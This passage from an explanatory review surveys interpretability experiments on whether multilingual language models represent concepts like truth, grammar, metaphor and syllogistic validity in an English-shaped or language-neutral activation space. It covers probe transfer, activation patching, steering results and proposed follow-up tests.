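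A difference in noise could produce the same result. If the concept stands out more clearly in English activations, as in Case C, ten English sentences will give a more accurate estimate of a shared direction than ten Dutch ones. To remove this advantage, the Dutch vectors could be built from more sentences, until two independent Dutch vectors agreed as well as two English ones. If English vectors still worked better, that would be much stronger evidence for an English-shaped space.

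A third experiment took the activations for the same question about a country's capital in two languages, such as English and Dutch, and mixed them. Accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages, as it would if each activation were the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language. The models tended to answer the mixtures in English.

The lean towards English seems to depend on model size. In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to compare the probability of each answer in the prompt's language with that of its English translation. In the middle layers of the smaller models, the English answers were more probable, while in Gemma 2 27B the answers in the prompt's language became more probable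 from layer 22 onwards. Accuracy tended to be lower in languages whose answers had a greater advantage over English. Tokenization may explain some of this correlation. Lim and colleagues average the probability over the tokens of an answer, and if a tokenizer splits a word into many fragments, the later fragments are easy to predict, which raises the average. Languages with little training text tend to have both many fragments per word and low accuracy.

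Lim and colleagues tested whether shifting a model's activations toward English helps. They subtracted the mean activation for translated prompts from the mean for the English originals, then added the difference while the model processed the other language. Xiao and colleagues used the same kind of difference to correct a frozen probe, but here the model continues to run with the shifted activations. The accuracy gains that Lim and colleagues report are for the smaller models. Shifting activations away from English reduced accuracy significantly. If larger models do rely more on each language's own representations, a result about transfer in an 8-billion-parameter model may not hold for a much larger one.

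### Repairing wrong answers with English activations

Similar activations for a question and its English translation may be only a side effect of the model understanding both. To test whether the similarity affects the answer, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can you map it to English?*, took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. A four-option reading-comprehension test had 148 such questions for Italian. The researchers ran each question in both languages and copied the activation at the second-to-last token from the English run into the Italian run.

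Copying the English activation at layer 14 corrected 68.9% of the answers. That activation might have carried only the letter of the right option, so Ravisankar and colleagues also copied activations from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. For 41.2% of the questions, only the matching English question corrected the answer. The other 27.7% can't be attributed to the meaning of the text. Copying the last token's activation at the last layer corrected nearly every answer, but this is trivial because the model then gives its English answer.

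The matched corrections show that the later layers can use an English activation to answer an Italian question. Both an English-shaped space and a neutral one would allow this, because the English run successfully represented the same content. Ravisankar and colleagues paired every language only with English. In a neutral space, if the model answers a question correctly in Spanish, the Spanish activations should correct its Italian answer about as well as English ones do. Italian activations should also correct the model's English answer when it gets a question right in Italian but wrong in English.

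### Shared features in activations that reveal the language

Comparing the components of probes trained in many languages avoids the focus on English. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes for concepts such as number, gender and tense in up to 23 languages, at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features and picked the 32 features with the most influence on each probe. For the same concept, different languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

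To see how much the probes depended on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. The average performance of the Llama probes fell to 61%, near chance. A feature could count as shared in that test if it was influential in just two closely related languages, but removing only the most widely shared quarter of the features lowered performance almost as much, to 64%.

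The degree of sharing was similar in both models, although Llama's training text was over 90% English and Aya's developers designed it for 23 languages. Sharing evidently doesn't require heavy reliance on English. However, the autoencoders may exaggerate the sharing, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on mostly English text, so they were unlikely to learn a feature that occurs only in Turkish. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders also reconstruct other languages well. This reduces the concern but doesn't show that the autoencoders captured all the features specific to those languages.

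A model's activations can share features across languages and still encode which language the text is in. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained linear classifiers on six models to identify whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese from its last token's activation. Before the first layer, accuracy was about 20%, which is chance for five languages, probably because the last token is often the same punctuation mark in several of them. After one layer, it was at least 93% in every model. It stayed high in later layers, and the average over all layers ranged from 85.5% in GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and Lee's summary gives an overall figure of 99.8%, which doesn't match these results.

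Two languages can share a concept in a model's activations even if a classifier can tell from those activations which language the text is in. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the offset of (0, 3) would let a classifier identify the language without changing any of the English probe's scores. Even the offset in Case A left the concept direction the same.

"Independent of language" can therefore mean two things. It can mean that the concept has the same direction in every language, or that the activations contain no information about the language. Kim and Lee's results are strong evidence against the second, at least for those five languages, but they don't bear on the first. A truth direction that changes with the language, like the term t_L considered for German, would count against a shared direction. A direct test would fit two classifiers to statements in English and Thai. The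 first would have a single direction and a separate threshold for each language. The second would have a separate direction for each language too. If the second did no better on new statements, the test would provide no evidence that the direction differs between the two languages.

### Directions that a model uses

A probe can also find a shared direction that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. Suppose two coordinates of an activation both separate true from false statements, but the later layers use only the second. A probe that uses the first will classify the statements well, yet changing that coordinate will never change an answer. If the first coordinate were common to all languages and the second were different in each, an English probe based on the first would transfer perfectly, even though the model answers from a separate representation in every language.

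Brinkmann and colleagues set single shared features to extreme values while Llama translated among English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to change, for example, a singular into a plural. But some features with a large effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the model's output. To support a claim about the concepts a model uses, an English direction should therefore change the model's behaviour in the other language as well as classify its activations.

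Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, combined a transferred probe with steering. The task was to decide whether a conclusion follows from two premises, which models often confuse with whether the conclusion is plausible. A probe trained on English activations classified each syllogism as valid or invalid. The method then moved the activation h towards the average English activation C of the class that the probe had chosen:

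new activation = h + α(C − h)

In Gemma-2-9B, the English-trained probe's accuracy fell from 97% in English to an average of 92% across nine other languages. It fell from 97% to 87% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 92% to 83% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 93% to 81% in Mistral-7B. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the models' answers before and after steering.

| Model | German | Swahili | Bengali | Telugu |
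|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 64.4 → 89.6 | 62.9 → 67.8 | 63.9 → 78.0 | 71.2 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.3 → 89.6 | 63.9 → 67.0 | 66.5 → 72.7 | 64.3 → 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3 → 81.5 | 56.2 → 63.1 | 61.5 → 57.2 | 58.6 → 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4 → 85.9 | 52.5 → 65.6 | 58.5 → 69.9 | 63.3 → 73.6 |

The gains in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu are much smaller than in German, and Mistral gets worse in two of those three languages. Llama's average over all ten languages, including English, rose from 58.9% to 80.3%, which is the headline relative gain of 36%.

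Maraia and colleagues set α to 1, which makes the steered activation equal to C, so it contains no information about the syllogism except the probe's prediction. When that prediction was right, the models answered correctly at least 97% of the time, on average, outside English. Later layers can therefore use an English average to produce the right answer in another language. But C may represent "answer *valid*" rather than validity, much as some of the unrelated English activations in the Italian experiment supplied only an answer letter.

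The losses come mainly from the probe. Mistral's 49.6% in Telugu is at chance, and the bias score reported with it is almost exactly what a model would get by giving every syllogism the same verdict. An offset could cause this, as in Case A. Because the only probe was trained on English, the smaller gains in the other two languages could reflect either a different direction or a weak signal.

### Steering towards metaphor and irony

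Steering from several source languages can test whether English has a special role. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, steered four models using English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. They built mean-difference directions from up to 500 figurative and 500 literal sentences. They then added each direction while the model processed a literal sentence, which it had to continue. Another model judged whether the continuation was figurative in the intended way.

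The share of figurative continuations rose in 369 of the 416 combinations of model, category and two different languages. On average, it rose by 17.2 percentage points for metaphor, 5.6 for idiom, 5.1 for irony and 1.0 for sarcasm. Steering also made the text less coherent. In Qwen3-8B, the average coherence rating, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.78 to 2.99 with another language's direction and to 3.07 with the language's own.

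Bengali directions produced some of the largest gains in other languages, which is unexpected if English is the centre. Yet Bengali responded least to steering. In Qwen3-8B, directions from other languages slightly reduced the average share of figurative continuations in Bengali, and Bengali's own directions raised it only from 1.1% to 2.9%. The model may represent metaphor in Bengali well but be poor at writing it. The judging model was also less reliable in Bengali, so it may have missed some figurative continuations.

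Liu and colleagues also averaged the directions from all the languages except the one they were steering. For metaphor in Qwen3-8B, this average beat the language's own direction by 31.6 points in Spanish and 30.0 in German, but did 28.0 points worse in Italian. As with the averaged words in the translation experiment, an average can do better than a single direction even if the languages are only partly aligned. German also had few examples to build a direction from, so its own direction was probably noisy. When they removed the shared part from each language's own direction, metaphors became rarer by 23.8 points in Spanish and 16.4 in German, but only by 7.8 in Italian. The Italian direction seems to rely largely on something that the other languages' directions lack.

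These directions may be similar partly because of genre. The literal sentences were picture captions, so a direction could represent the difference between captions and more literary writing, which would also transfer between languages. Liu and colleagues repeated the same-language tests with literal sentences from the same sources as the figurative ones, and most of the gains persisted. They didn't repeat the cross-language tests with those sentences.

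### Which tests cover truth or sentiment?

Most of the experiments that could distinguish the three accounts concern words, grammar, logic or style. The table shows which of the tests described so far have been applied to truth or sentiment in generative models.

| Test | Truth of statements | Sentiment or emotion |
|---|---|---|
| English linear probe applied to another language | German statements | A French passage, with no score |
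| Linear probe transferred between two languages other than English | None | None |
| Activations moved towards their English counterparts | Factual claims in seven languages | None |
| Steering with something learned from English | None | Emotion, with a small network |
| Concept averaged over languages and patched in | None | None |
| Sparse features compared between languages | None | Emotion words in English and Chinese |

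In the second row, the closest substitute for truth is false premises, which Xiao and colleagues studied by transferring probes among eight languages. Ahmad and colleagues moved whole activations, and Reichman and colleagues steered emotion with a non-linear network, so neither result is evidence for a single English direction. Marks and Tegmark steered with a linear truth direction, but only on English sentences.

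The most useful missing experiment would be to steer a model with truth directions from several languages. Researchers could estimate one direction each from English, Thai and Hindi statements, using enough examples to make the three estimates equally reliable, and add each direction while the model judges false statements in Hindi. If the Hindi direction changed the answers and the other two had no effect, the model would be using a separate representation for Hindi. If the English direction worked and the Thai one didn't, that would favour a representation space shaped by English. Equal effects from all three would be the best evidence yet for a language-neutral space, provided that random directions of the same size had no effect and the steered model still answered unrelated Hindi questions normally.
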